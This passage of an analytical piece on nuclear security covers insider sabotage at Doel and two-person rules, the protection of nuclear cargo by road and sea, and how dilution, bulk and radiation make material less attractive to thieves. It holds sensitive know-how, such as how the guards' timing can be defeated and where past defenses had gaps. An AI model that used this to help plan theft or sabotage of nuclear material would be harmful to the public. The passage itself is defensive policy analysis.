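Federal prosecutors considered terrorism, though nobody claimed responsibility. Another possibility was an employee with a grudge. *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor* (The Brussels Times) reports that the prosecutors released a composite portrait of a suspect more than five years later. The Brussels Times (2021) reported that the investigation had ended inconclusively after seven years, while BRF says the authorities closed the file in 2022. Nobody has publicly established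 who opened the valve or why.

The regulator changed the rules at Doel and at Tihange, Belgium's other nuclear power station, without waiting for an answer. It required more cameras and a new badge system, and fewer people had access to the area where the sabotage took place. It also extended a "four eyes" rule from some sensitive operations to all of them.

Accounts of this rule differ. Bens described it as a second person visually checking each operation. The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations* says that employees could enter certain areas only in pairs. A rule against entering alone might have stopped a saboteur working alone, but a check on approved operations would not have, because nobody had ordered the valve opened.

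The wider rule also exposed staff to more radiation, because two people had to be present for work that one could do. Bens therefore expected to review which operations needed two people.

### Bunn and Sagan's ten lessons

Doel's workers had all passed a security check, which the authorities repeated every five years. Bens acknowledged that the checks could not catch someone who became a threat between them. Relying too much on background checks is one of the ten mistakes that Bunn and Sagan describe, using cases from banks, armies, intelligence agencies and nuclear sites.

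Most of their lessons are warnings against comfortable assumptions. Managers should not assume that insider threats exist only in other organizations, that background checks will solve the problem or that colleagues will report warning signs. They should not rule out conspiracies, rely on any single measure or assume that staff follow the rules. Disgruntled employees deserve attention, and so do careless or misguided ones who mean no harm. Insiders may know the security measures well enough to get around them, so managers need plans for limiting the damage if prevention fails.

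Smirnov's case illustrates several of these lessons. He told Frontline that it would not have occurred to any of his colleagues to suspect him, and he knew exactly how large a discrepancy the accounts allowed. Sharif Mobley's case is more worrying. He worked at five US nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and spoke to colleagues about holy war. Apparently none of them reported it, although the rules required them to. Yemeni authorities arrested Mobley in 2010 over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

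Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97 percent of the insiders had worried a supervisor or coworker beforehand. The study started with people who had already committed sabotage, so this figure doesn't show how likely a worrying employee is to become a saboteur. At a hypothetical plant with 1,000 employees, 50 might behave in ways that worry their colleagues, and only one of the 50 might be dangerous. Managers should look into all 50 reports, but they cannot treat everyone reported as a saboteur.

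Treating staff better may be a cheaper precaution. In the same study, 92 percent of the attacks followed a setback at work such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. Bunn and Sagan recommend complaint procedures that lead to visible results, rewards for good work and action against bullying bosses. But they admit that nobody knows how much disgruntlement adds to the risk of nuclear theft or sabotage.

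### Can two people watch each other?

The two-person rule fails if both people take part in the crime. In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to work together to open the vault. The thieves forced both managers to help by holding their families hostage. Prosecutors charged one manager with participating willingly, but a court acquitted him. Background checks would not have prevented the robbery, since a loyal employee may still give in to save a relative.

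Conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. In 1998, a group of insiders at a large Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb. Yet when Bunn and a colleague surveyed nuclear security experts, none of them rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Adding guards would not fully solve the problem, because guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts from guarded non-nuclear sites in the same database.

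The 10 percent figure can also support the rule. If most insiders act alone, making them recruit a partner should deter many of them, since anyone they approach might report them. But conspiracies could make up a larger share of thefts at a site with a two-person rule, because the rule makes it harder to steal alone.

Inattention may be a more common problem than collusion. Suppose a distracted partner has a one-in-ten chance of noticing each removal. Over 26 removals, the partner has about a 94 percent chance of noticing at least one. A saboteur who acts once faces a one-in-ten chance of being noticed, so a weak check works much better against repeated theft than against a single act of sabotage.

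That calculation assumes that the thief cannot tell when the partner is paying attention. Smirnov chose moments when his colleagues were out of the room, so more removals did not necessarily mean more chances of getting caught. Equipment can also be predictable. At one Russian institute in the mid-2000s, staff switched off a sensitive portal monitor every Thursday because work in the next building kept triggering it, and every insider knew that the exit was easier to pass that day.

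Bunn and Sagan want sites to design their defenses against small groups of insiders and to have creative people look for ways around those defenses. They concede that realistic tests are difficult. Staff who know that a test is under way are likely to watch their partners more closely, while a secret test could put the person playing the thief in danger from armed guards.

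## How is nuclear material protected on the road and at sea?

When nuclear material leaves a site, it loses the protection of the site's fences, sensors and exit searches. Armed guards travel with it, but they do not control the road or sea around them, and help may be a long way off. The truck or ship therefore has to provide much of the delay that a building would. In the United States, NNSA uses trailers that resist entry. Ships carrying plutonium fuel from Europe to Japan rely on the weight of the casks, about 100 tonnes each, and have no crane on board that could lift them.

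### Why thieves might take the whole truck

At a fixed site, sensors can detect attackers who still have some distance to cover. On a public road, anyone can drive up beside a truck, so the guards may learn of an attack only when it begins. The travel time R is then close to zero, and the condition for denying the task, G < R + D, becomes G < D.

The escorts travel with the material, so their response time is very short. But the attackers choose the place and may bring enough people to win the first fight. If they win, the material is safe only if the dwell time D is longer than reinforcements take to arrive.

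Thieves can also take the whole vehicle and open it somewhere else, which they could not do with a vault. Suppose thieves need 60 minutes to open a trailer but only five to drive it away, and reinforcements arrive after 30 minutes. The thieves will be gone 25 minutes before help comes. Walls that took 120 minutes to open would make no difference, because the thieves would still leave after five.

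The dwell time is the shorter of the two:

D = min(time to open the vehicle, time to take it away)

If the guards can immobilize the trailer, the thieves have to open it where it stands, and reinforcements arrive 30 minutes before the thieves can finish. Most of the delay from immobilization therefore comes from the time it takes to break through the trailer's walls. Tracking also helps, because the authorities may still recover a stolen truck if they can follow it.

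Once a truck is immobilized, guards can no longer drive it out of an ambush. As with smoke and foam, someone has to decide when to use immobilization, and a mistake could leave nuclear cargo stuck on a highway.

### From the Safe Secure Trailer to the Mobile Guardian Transporter

NNSA and its predecessors have moved nuclear weapons and materials since 1947, sometimes by commercial transport, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Office of Secure Transportation's Agent Qualifications for Work Performance and Missions* (2023). The Office of Secure Transportation, which now runs these shipments, was established in 1975. Sandia Labs' *Safeguards for the physical protection of nuclear materials and facilities*, testimony from the same year, described a special vehicle, the Safe-Secure Trailer, and an accompanying nationwide voice network.

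The Safe-Secure Trailer carried tear gas to deter intruders, according to The War Zone, a defense news site. It also had explosive bolts that could shear away the rear axles, so nobody could tow it.

New Atlas reports that its successor, the SafeGuards Transporter, has been in use since the 1990s. The War Zone says the trailer's walls can release sticky foam to trap thieves. It also cites a 2017 Los Angeles Times story about a system that gives intruders electric shocks. That story did not mention tear gas or explosive bolts, so it is unclear whether the newer trailer has them.

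Even less is public about the third vehicle, the Mobile Guardian Transporter. The Kansas City National Security Campus, the NNSA plant responsible for building it, mentions only "various deterrents to prevent the unauthorized removal of cargo" in *New Mexico Operations partners with Sandia Labs on critical secure transportation mission*. The plant also describes the vehicle as unassuming from the outside, which should make it harder to pick out in traffic.

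Sandia National Laboratories designed the new trailer from a "clean sheet of paper," according to its *Successful crash test meets major milestone for nuclear deterrence program*. The trailer's first full-scale crash test, in 2020, was also the laboratory's first in two decades. Engineers launched a truck into the side of the stationary trailer. New Atlas reports that the prototype took 13 months to build and another six to fit with instruments.

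In the fall of 2025, rockets drove a second prototype vehicle, carrying mock nuclear weapons, head-on into a barrier. Sandia Lab News' *Sandia conducts next-level test for secure transportation vehicle* (2026) reports that the test used about three dozen cameras and nearly 500 channels of data, when engineers would normally consider a test with 100 channels complex. The team met all its objectives and is using the results to build a computer model of other crashes.

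Both tests were meant to show that in an accident the cargo would stay secure and would not endanger people nearby. A trailer that protects its cargo in a crash may also protect it if attackers ram the trailer, but the tests did not measure how long the trailer would keep out people with tools.

The trailer was not yet in full production in August 2026. Sandia was still analyzing the second crash test, and NNSA must qualify the design before production can begin. The Kansas City National Security Campus has received a pre-production chassis and expects full-rate production in 2029, nine years after the first crash test. Meanwhile, it is repairing and refurbishing the SafeGuards Transporters, whose design will have been on the road for about three decades or more by 2029. NNSA expects the replacement to serve into the 2050s.

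The U.S. Department of Energy lists a secure transport budget of $354.2 million for 2025 and $448.8 million for 2026, and a request of $587.1 million for 2027, about two-thirds more than in 2025. These figures cover the whole program, so the price of the new trailer can't be worked out from them.

Some new spending is for equipment outside the trailer. ExchangeMonitor's *Kratos wins $156M NNSA contract for mobile counter-drone platforms* (2026) reports that the Office of Secure Transportation will use mobile drone defenses supplied under a $156 million contract.

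### The agents and the control center

A trailer can only delay thieves, so the office also needs people to fight them and a way to call for help. Sandia National Laboratories (2008) listed the main parts of the system as vehicles, federal agents, a nationwide support network, and a communications and command center. The agents guard the cargo, ride in separate escort vehicles, and take charge of the response in an emergency.

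An immobilized trailer with thick walls is much less useful if nobody outside the convoy knows about the attack. In the hypothetical attack, calling for help 20 minutes late would reduce the margin from 30 minutes to 10.

To go on missions, agents need a security clearance, regular training and certification under the Human Reliability Program, which checks whether people are fit to work with nuclear weapons and materials. Between November 2021 and February 2023, the DOE Office of Inspector General examined whether agents met these requirements and found that they did.

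That result is less reassuring because DOE had relaxed some of the requirements during the pandemic. It suspended drug and alcohol testing in April 2020, and the office did not resume it until June 2022. The inspectors sampled 57 agents' records and found 44 that showed no testing had taken place and did not mention that DOE had allowed this.

The office's training records also did not match its list of job requirements. The tracking system omitted correct radio use, which was on the list, and included a test with protective masks that was not. NNSA has since compared the records and promised to do so every year. It does not believe the errors led to an unqualified agent going on a mission.

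The inspectors checked paperwork and did not stage a mock attack, so a good rating, as at Livermore, would not show how well the agents fight.

### Plutonium fuel on the way to Japan

Japan sent much of its used reactor fuel to France and Britain, where plants separated out the plutonium. Most of the plutonium returned to Japan has traveled as mixed oxide fuel (MOX), a blend of plutonium and uranium. Pacific Nuclear Transport Limited (PNTL), a British company, carries it on purpose-built ships.

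The ninth shipment of MOX fuel from France to Japan left Cherbourg on September 6, 2025, with 32 fuel assemblies, according to Orano's *Arrival of the MOX Shipment from France to Japan* (2025). The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 9th MOX fuel shipment to Japan* (2025) gives its arrival date as November 17. The World Nuclear Association's *Japanese Waste and MOX Shipments From Europe* lists 1,353 kilograms of plutonium in a 2010 shipment that also carried 32 assemblies.

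MOX ships usually sail around southern Africa and north through the Tasman Sea. They spend little time near land, which keeps them away from attackers based on the coast but also far from help. Smith, a security scholar at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, therefore argues in *Maritime security and nuclear cargoes* that a cargo in mid-ocean needs more built-in delay than one near the coast, where forces are on standby.

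The cask provides most of that delay. It is a forged-steel container of about 100 tonnes, and it fits so closely in the hold that nobody can remove its end lids until a crane has lifted it out. The heavy covers over the hold also need lifting gear. For the most sensitive cargoes, the operators remove the ship's own cranes before it sails. BBC News' *A floating target for al-Qaeda?* (2002) adds that the casks are bolted down.

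As with the heavy boxes at Oak Ridge, most of the weight is there for safety. The thieves in the earlier vault example had one lifting machine to share, but the ship has none, so thieves there would have to bring their own or sail to a port that has one.

Hijackers at sea could need days to reach a port where they could unload the cargo. Suppose they seize a ship 2,000 nautical miles from the nearest port with a strong enough crane. At 13 knots, the trip would take more than six days. A warship 3,000 nautical miles from the same port could reach it in five days at 25 knots, before the hijackers could unload anything. Even though the guards had failed to deny access to the ship, there would still be time to deny the task.

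This works only if the authorities know where the ship is. Smith says they track the ship and its cargo continuously from the start of the voyage and would know of any interference at once. The hijackers would also have to find a port willing to let them unload.

| | Truck on a public road | Ship in mid-ocean |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of an attack | Possibly the attack itself | Probably a vessel approaching across open water |
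| What delays a thief | Trailer walls and immobilization | Hatch covers, heavy casks and the lack of a crane |
| Outside help | Probably much closer | Possibly days away |
| Secrecy | An ordinary-looking vehicle | Operators announce the ships and, after departure, the route |

The last difference means that the guards cannot rely on attackers failing to find the ship, which spends ten weeks on an announced route. According to PNTL's *Information disclosure policy for MOX transports* (2013), the company names the ships and the port before departure, and gives the route and approximate arrival date afterwards. It withholds some other details for security reasons.

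### Two armed freighters or a naval escort?

An international convention on protecting nuclear material requires escorts to watch Category I shipments constantly and stay in close contact with forces that could help. It allows different kinds of escort, and Japan's shipments have used two.

In November 1992, the Akatsuki Maru left Cherbourg carrying separated plutonium, escorted by a Japanese government vessel. The ship sailed 30,000 kilometers without stopping and arrived in January (Kubo, Matsushima and colleagues, 1995, *Sea Transport of Plutonium by the Akatsuki Maru*). The escort was a large patrol craft with two helicopters, but critics still wanted a naval frigate.

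The first MOX shipment, in 1999, had no separate escort. The freighters Pacific Pintail and Pacific Teal both carried fuel, and each protected the other. They arrived without incident, but The Japan Times (1999) reported that activists and defense experts had criticized the arrangement.

PNTL still uses ships in pairs. PNTL's *Security* says the two ships now equipped for MOX, the Pacific Heron and the Pacific Egret, have naval cannon and other protection, only some of which is visible from outside. Armed British police stay on board for the whole voyage. Smith adds that the ships have advanced surveillance equipment and would probably notice anyone approaching.

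The operators have also considered insiders. Few crew members leave each year, so planting someone among them would be slow, and a two-person rule applies in sensitive areas. Even two insiders working together would still have to get past the cask.

In May 2002, when rejected fuel from the 1999 voyage was about to return from Japan, a British minister told parliament that these precautions made the security risks "negligible," according to Hansard (2002), the official record. The member of parliament who had asked about the shipment also asked whether anyone had tested the people and equipment in a simulated attack, but the minister's answer did not address this.

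PNTL calls its security record "flawless." With only nine MOX shipments by 2025, and no public account of a serious attack on any of them, that record is little evidence of how well the defenses would work. The ships may have deterred attackers, or nobody may have wanted to attack them.

Jane's Foreign Report, a defense newsletter, judged in 1999 that the freighters could repel "only a lightly armed attack," although it later conceded that a film-style master criminal was unlikely to seize them. Edwin Lyman of the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington research group, told BBC News in 2002 that shipment was "the weakest link" and that moving MOX at that time was irresponsible. British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), which owned the ships, replied that it had reviewed its security and made changes.

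Smith reached almost the opposite conclusion, calling the packaging an "insuperable barrier" to removing the cargo. Jane's and Smith could both be right, because Jane's was judging whether the guards could keep attackers off the ship, while Smith's strongest argument is about what happens if the guards fail. A well-armed group might defeat the guards and still be unable to get the fuel out of the hold.

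Sabotage is harder to dismiss, because a saboteur does not need a crane or a port. Lyman thought terrorists might try to spread the plutonium without taking it off the ship. Smith replied that the casks and the ships resist fire, that double hulls make sinking very unlikely, and that an attack would probably not breach the casks. That argument depends on how strong the casks are. Their weight would delay a thief for days, but it would not give the guards comparable time against a saboteur.

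### Shorter voyages and lighter casks

The case for the Japan voyages does not automatically apply to other shipments. In 2003 and 2004, a working group that included BNFL, its regulator and its critics held nine two-day meetings on security. The Environment Council's *Security Working Group Final Report* (2004) records 60 agreed recommendations, but no agreement on transporting MOX by sea.

The group's members disagreed about planned voyages within Europe. Some believed the proposed ship was much more vulnerable than those used for Japan, and that BNFL had chosen it more to suit the destination port than for security. Others thought the arrangements were appropriate. The group could not settle the question because it had only limited classified briefings and did not see the official description of the threat.

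Smith's account partly supports both sides. Ships on European routes are closer to help, so they don't need to delay a thief for as long. But Smith also says that their cargo may stay on the vehicles that will carry it onward by road. This saves work at the port, including the lifting that would slow a thief on a ship to Japan.

Equipment at the ports and power stations also limits how heavy a cask can be. *CASKS DEVELOPMENT FOR MOX TRANSPORTATION FROM FRANCE TO JAPAN* (Viallon, Stachetti and Takeda, 2007) describes a cask of about 20 tons for the road journey from the French fuel plant to the harbor and a heavy one for the sea. The lighter cask also goes by sea to Japanese power stations that cannot handle the heavy one. PNTL has adapted one of its ships to carry a 150-tonne cask for used MOX fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Ship modified for transport of used MOX fuel*.

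A 20-ton cask is still far too heavy to move by hand, but more machines can lift it. On the road to the harbor, the guards therefore have to rely less on the cask and more on the truck, their escorts and quick backup.

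## Can nuclear material be made less worth stealing?

Governments can make nuclear material less worth stealing by changing the material itself. They can dilute it, keep it in a chemical form that needs more processing, build it into something heavy or leave it highly radioactive. Thieves who get past the guards, walls and casks will then struggle to use what they steal. This works better for uranium than for plutonium, and it does little against sabotage.

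Making the material harder to use can greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, even if the guards perform no better. The guards in an earlier example stop 72 percent of detected attacks, so 28 percent succeed. Suppose successful thieves have a 50 percent chance of being able to use the material. Then 14 percent of detected attacks end in catastrophe. If changing the material lowers that chance to 5 percent, the figure falls to 1.4 percent. To get the same result with the original material, the guards would have to stop about 97 percent of detected attacks.

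### What each change costs a thief

Thieves have to carry more material if it is dilute. In the vault example, freeing 12 containers with one lifting machine took 36 minutes. If the site dilutes the material to a quarter of its strength and keeps the same containers, the thieves need 48 containers and 144 minutes. The dwell time D is four times as long, which gives the guards more time to deny the task.

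Thieves who get away still have to turn the material into something they can use, and the authorities can prevent the worst outcome if they find the material before the thieves finish. This work may take the thieves much longer than getting past any wall, but they are also much harder to find once they have left the site. Stopping them at this stage counts as denial of task only if planners define the task as using the material rather than just stealing it.

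| Property | Extra work for thieves | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Carry more, then separate the useful part | Some mixtures are easier to separate than others |
| Chemical form | Process the material before using it | Some groups may have the skills |
| Bulk | Bring lifting equipment and a large vehicle | Little help if thieves can open the object on the spot |
| Radiation | Work behind heavy shielding | Fades with age and may act too slowly |

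Regulators sometimes accept bulk as protection against theft. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Materials Licensing* proposes to exempt large radioactive components, such as old steam generators, from some security rules, on the grounds that thieves would need cranes, could not easily hide the work, and would take long enough for staff to notice. The proposal covers radioactive material in general, not plutonium or enriched uranium, but the reasoning is the same as for the heavy casks on the ships to Japan.

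Making nuclear material less useful deters only thieves who know it is less useful. Leonid Smirnov stole uranium before he had found a buyer, and a thief like him might take diluted material too.

### How DOE rates attractiveness

The Department of Energy (DOE) rates how useful each nuclear material would be to someone who stole it, and calls this rating attractiveness. Its 2026 order keeps five levels, from A to E. Level A contains only assembled weapons and test devices. Nobody can dilute a finished weapon, so its designers have to find ways to disable it instead. Level E includes highly irradiated material, very weak solutions and uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235. Levels B to D depend on the material's purity and form, and on how much processing it would need.

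The security category depends on the material's attractiveness level and its quantity. Level C material is less attractive than Level B material, and it takes more of it to reach a given category. No amount of Level D material reaches Category I, and Level E material always stays in Category IV. A site with both Level B and Level C material may count the Level C material at less than its full quantity when adding up the total.

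The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023), which the new order replaced, explains that the strictest controls should go to the types and quantities of material that would be most effective in a nuclear explosive. The department's *Physical Protection of Special Nuclear Material and Vital Equipment* (1988) already required sites to grade their protection by category.

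A site can therefore save money on guards by moving its material down a level. This gives managers a good reason to process material into less attractive forms, but also a reason to argue for a lower rating than the material deserves. Under the 2023 order, the federal official who accepted a site's security risks made the final decision in disputes about a rating.

Fixed levels also mean that a small change in the material can greatly change the protection it requires. If a site dilutes a large stock just enough to move it from Level C to Level D, the stock leaves Category I and may need far fewer guards, although a thief would find it only slightly harder to use.

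Material that is diluted enough can leave the system of controls altogether. Under the 2023 order, one way for solid waste to qualify for final disposal was to contain no more than 0.1 percent special nuclear material. DOE's directives did not specify a method for ending the controls, so contractors and officials wrote their own guidance, the Energy Facility Contractors Group's *Termination of Safeguards Controls Best Business Practices* (2014).

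The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) categorizes material by quantity and, for uranium, enrichment, but not by attractiveness level. Durán, Garrett and Garrett, in *Used Fuel Storage Security*, give the example of an unused assembly of MOX, the plutonium fuel that the ships carry to Japan. DOE would protect it as Category II and the NRC as Category I, so the same assembly could need more protection at a company's plant than at a government laboratory.

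### Does radiation stop a thief in time?

US rules have long treated highly radioactive material as self-protecting. To qualify under NRC rules, it must produce a radiation dose of more than 100 rems an hour at three feet with no shielding, and it must be hard to separate from the other radioactive substances mixed with it. Durán and colleagues explain that the NRC does not consider used fuel from power reactors an attractive target for thieves, because it is large, hot and dangerous to handle.

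DOE used a similar threshold, 100 rems an hour, which it derived from a lethal dose. When it drew up its table, experts generally accepted that a dose of 250 to 450 rems would kill half the people who received it. DOE took the midpoint, 350 rems, and calculated that a rate of about 117 rems an hour would deliver it in three hours. It then rounded that rate to 100.

A dose of radiation can kill thieves without stopping the theft, because radiation sickness may take weeks to kill. Radiation can deny the task only if it disables the thieves before the dwell time runs out. Thieves who finish in minutes would receive only a small fraction of the dose on which the rule is based.

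In 2005, Coates and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory studied what dose rate from used research and test reactor fuel would keep someone from completing a task. According to Durán and colleagues, Coates's group found that radiation would significantly affect a thief within minutes only at a dose rate far above the official threshold, and that even this higher rate offered limited protection. Used fuel from power reactors falls below the higher rate within about ten years.

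An older Nuclear Regulatory Commission paper had also concluded that the threshold was no longer appropriate. Several thieves could share the dose or bring shielding, and a dedicated group might not care about exposure. The paper expressed less concern about fuel from power reactors, because even a determined group would not have the heavy shielded casks needed to move it without serious injury. Radiation and bulk therefore work best together, since radiation forces thieves to bring shielding and the weight of the shielding slows them down.

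Regulators still kept the threshold. A revised rule described in another Nuclear Regulatory Commission paper let reactor operators average the readings from their used fuel, as long as no single piece fell below 50 rems an hour. Few insiders would know how radioactive any particular piece was, so thieves could not easily pick out the least radioactive ones. Operators whose fuel no longer qualified had 90 days to meet the full Category I requirements, with some extra protection in the meantime.

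The averaging was also meant to reduce the need for operators to run their reactors just to keep the fuel radioactive enough. Those runs would have satisfied the rule without doing much to stop a thief who could finish quickly.

The threshold also remained in use after the Oak Ridge research. It appears in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Requirements for physical protection of irradiated reactor fuel* (2013), which covers small shipments, and DOE's 2026 order still puts highly irradiated material in the lowest attractiveness level. In February 2026 the NRC dropped three proposed rules on securing used fuel and an underground repository, partly because its priorities had changed, according to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026).

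The protection also fades. After several decades, most of the radiation that reaches someone standing near used fuel comes from cesium-137, whose radioactivity halves about every 30 years. A hypothetical fuel assembly that gives off 800 rems an hour at that stage would give off 400 after 30 more years, 200 after 60 and 100 after 90. In preliminary calculations, Durán and colleagues found that fuel from the two common types of US power reactor would fall below the threshold after roughly 100 to 150 years. Their newer calculations gave dose rates about half as high, which would bring the date forward by one half-life, or about 30 years.

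This matters because the NRC was considering storage for up to 300 years. Durán and colleagues recommended that planners give no credit for self-protection over such long periods. Old fuel might then count as Category I, and a storage site designed to prevent sabotage might have to prevent theft too.

Radiation makes material more dangerous to steal, but it can also make the material more harmful if a saboteur releases it. Leaving fuel highly radioactive may therefore reduce the number of guards needed to stop thieves, but not saboteurs.

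### The spent fuel standard

After the Cold War, the United States declared about 50 metric tons of its plutonium surplus, according to S&P Global. The National Academy of Sciences' *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* (1994) proposed that any disposal method should make such plutonium roughly as hard to use in weapons as the plutonium in used fuel from commercial reactors. This became known as the spent fuel standard.

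The comparison makes sense because the world has much more plutonium in used commercial fuel than in surplus stocks. If the surplus were easier to use than the fuel, thieves would have reason to seek it out. Making it much harder to use than the fuel would add little benefit, because thieves could steal the fuel instead.

Besides theft, the National Academy of Sciences' later study, *Spent-Fuel Standard for Disposition of Excess Weapon Plutonium*, lists the risk that a country might put the plutonium back into its own weapons. A guarded vault protects the plutonium from thieves but does not stop the government that owns the vault from reusing it. Other countries might suspect a government of planning this even if it was not, which could damage arms control.

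The later study judged two ways of meeting the standard. One was to turn the plutonium into MOX and use it in a reactor, which leaves it in used fuel. The other was to place cans of plutonium inside a larger canister filled with highly radioactive waste. For the canister, the National Academy of Sciences first considered how well the whole object resisted attack, then the properties of its contents. A tougher package can therefore make up for more usable contents, as a stronger vault can at a site.

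The standard applies only to the finished product. Before plutonium reaches a reactor or a waste canister, workers have to take it out of storage, process it and often ship it, and it needs full protection throughout. The benchmark also gets weaker over time, because used fuel becomes less radioactive.

### Blending down uranium and converting reactors

The National Academy of Sciences noted that uranium is a simpler problem in principle. Engineers can blend highly enriched uranium with natural uranium, which contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235. The two are chemically almost identical, so a thief would need an enrichment plant to separate them.

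To dilute a mass P from enrichment x to enrichment y with uranium of enrichment z, the amount of blending material needed is:

M = P(x − y)/(y − z)

A plant can turn one ton of uranium enriched to 90 percent into reactor fuel enriched to 5 percent by mixing it with about 19.8 tons (85/4.3) of natural uranium, which makes 20.8 tons of fuel. Thieves would have to carry 18 times as much weight to get the same amount of uranium-235, and they would still have to enrich it.

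Under a 1993 agreement with the United States, Russia blended down 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from weapons and sold the product as fuel for American power reactors. The last shipment arrived in 2013. Because customers wanted the fuel, the program earned money while removing weapons material.

Research reactors are harder because many of them were designed around highly enriched fuel. A US program that began in 1978 has helped reactors around the world switch to uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. A reactor that replaces 90 percent fuel with 19.75 percent fuel needs about four and a half times as much uranium to keep the same amount of uranium-235. The core usually cannot grow, so engineers have to develop denser fuel.

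The most powerful research reactors are the hardest to convert. In 2005 the program asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory to study converting its High Flux Isotope Reactor. To match the reactor's best recent performance, the engineers needed a new fuel that could last 26 days at 85 megawatts.

Converting a reactor to low-enriched fuel removes the need to keep making, shipping and guarding highly enriched fuel for it. But someone still has to protect the old fuel until it leaves the site.

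### Bury surplus plutonium or use it as fuel?

Plutonium has no equivalent of natural uranium to blend with. Other substances can dilute it, but a capable group could in principle separate them again chemically. The US "dilute and dispose" program therefore buried the plutonium after diluting it, sending the mixture to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository deep in the salt beds of New Mexico. The government authorized the program in 2016 and sent the first material in 2022, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US Department of Energy makes plutonium available to industry* (2025).

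Russia and the United States agreed in 2011 to dispose of 34 metric tons of plutonium each, and Russia wanted both countries to use it as reactor fuel. Vladimir Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016 after rejecting the American plan for burial, S&P Global reports. Irradiating plutonium in a reactor changes the material, while burial mostly makes it hard to reach. A government that controls the repository could dig the plutonium up, but this would be a much bigger and more visible job than opening a vault, and it would be harder still for thieves.

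Cost was another problem. In 2019, a government watchdog estimated the program's cost at about $19 billion over three decades, according to Latitude Media's *DOE advances talks to fuel advanced nuclear reactors with old plutonium*.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered DOE to stop diluting and burying the plutonium and to offer it to companies for reactor fuel. That October, DOE invited companies to apply for 19.7 metric tons. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE selects five companies to negotiate receipt of surplus U.S. plutonium* lists 15.3 tons of oxide and 4.4 tons of metal. DOE may still return some of it to the burial program.

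By June 2026, the Department of Energy (DOE) was negotiating with Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear over surplus plutonium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US Department of Energy in negotiations with five companies over surplus plutonium* (2026). DOE (2026) described the plan as a way to turn a multibillion-dollar liability into "a national energy asset." The companies would pay to design, build, run and dismantle the processing plants. They must also submit plans for protecting the plutonium during transport, storage and disposal. Oklo says it plans to invest up to $2 billion in fuel plants, including some for surplus plutonium, under a partnership with the European developer newcleo.

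Critics doubt that companies can do this safely or afford it. Edwin Lyman, who called the MOX voyages irresponsible in 2002 and is now at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told the Miami Herald (2026) that burying the plutonium deep underground was the safest and most secure option. Kovac (2026) points out in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* that the United States has no reactors of the type that runs on mixed oxide fuel.

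Reactor fuel has the better end result, because used fuel meets the spent fuel standard by definition. The risk comes earlier, when the plutonium would have to travel to companies' plants and then to reactors, in forms that might need the strictest protection, after the government had spent years trying to keep such material at fewer sites. Burial also requires processing and transport, but not a fuel factory or a reactor. If the reactors open late or never, the plutonium could spend years at a commercial plant without becoming any harder to use. The burial program therefore looks safer against theft, unless the companies can show that they will turn plutonium into used fuel quickly.

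### The dispute over high-assay uranium

Most of the uranium measures rely on a single threshold, 20 percent uranium-235. Uranium below it counts as low-enriched, and DOE's order puts it in the least attractive level in any quantity. Today's common power reactors use fuel enriched to less than 5 percent. Several new designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5 and 20 percent.

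Kemp, Lyman and colleagues argued in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (Science, June 2024) that the line offers less protection than people assume. Planners once expected plutonium to become a common reactor fuel, and the extra risk from HALEU might have seemed insignificant by comparison. But uranium turned out to be plentiful, plutonium fuel never became common, and information that helps with weapon design has spread. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) adds that HALEU should not become a standard fuel without restrictions based on a security review by several government agencies.

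The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, disputed the article in an open letter to Science that September. Supporters of HALEU have some good arguments. Decades of reactor conversions relied on the 20 percent line and replaced far more worrying fuel. The NRC already requires more protection for large quantities of uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent than for ordinary reactor fuel.

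But the conversion program's success does not show that HALEU would be safe in much larger amounts. Research reactors have small cores, while a fleet of power reactors would put far more of the material into factories, trucks and storage buildings. A rule that works for small quantities may not work for large ones, and DOE's Level E has no upper limit.

Jill Hruby, then the head of NNSA, replied for the government in a letter that Science posted on January 2, 2025. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) reports that NNSA would seek an assessment of the risk. Kemp and colleagues had asked for one by experts at DOE's weapons laboratories. Hruby's decision suggests that NNSA took the question seriously, but not that it accepted Kemp and colleagues' answer. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because much of the relevant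 knowledge is secret.

The NRC has since moved toward the critics. In June 2026 it proposed new security rules, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), that would require owners of HALEU to protect it better against theft. Most of the proposal is about flexibility. The agency's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* says it would replace old prescriptive requirements and reduce unnecessary burdens on companies. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* opposes the rest of the proposal but calls the HALEU requirement "one bright spot." The group employs a co-author of the Science article, so it is not a neutral judge, but it had no reason to praise the NRC.

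DOE's order, issued two months later, left uranium enriched to below 20 percent in Level E. If the NRC adopts its proposal, the two agencies will have different rules for HALEU, as they already do for MOX.

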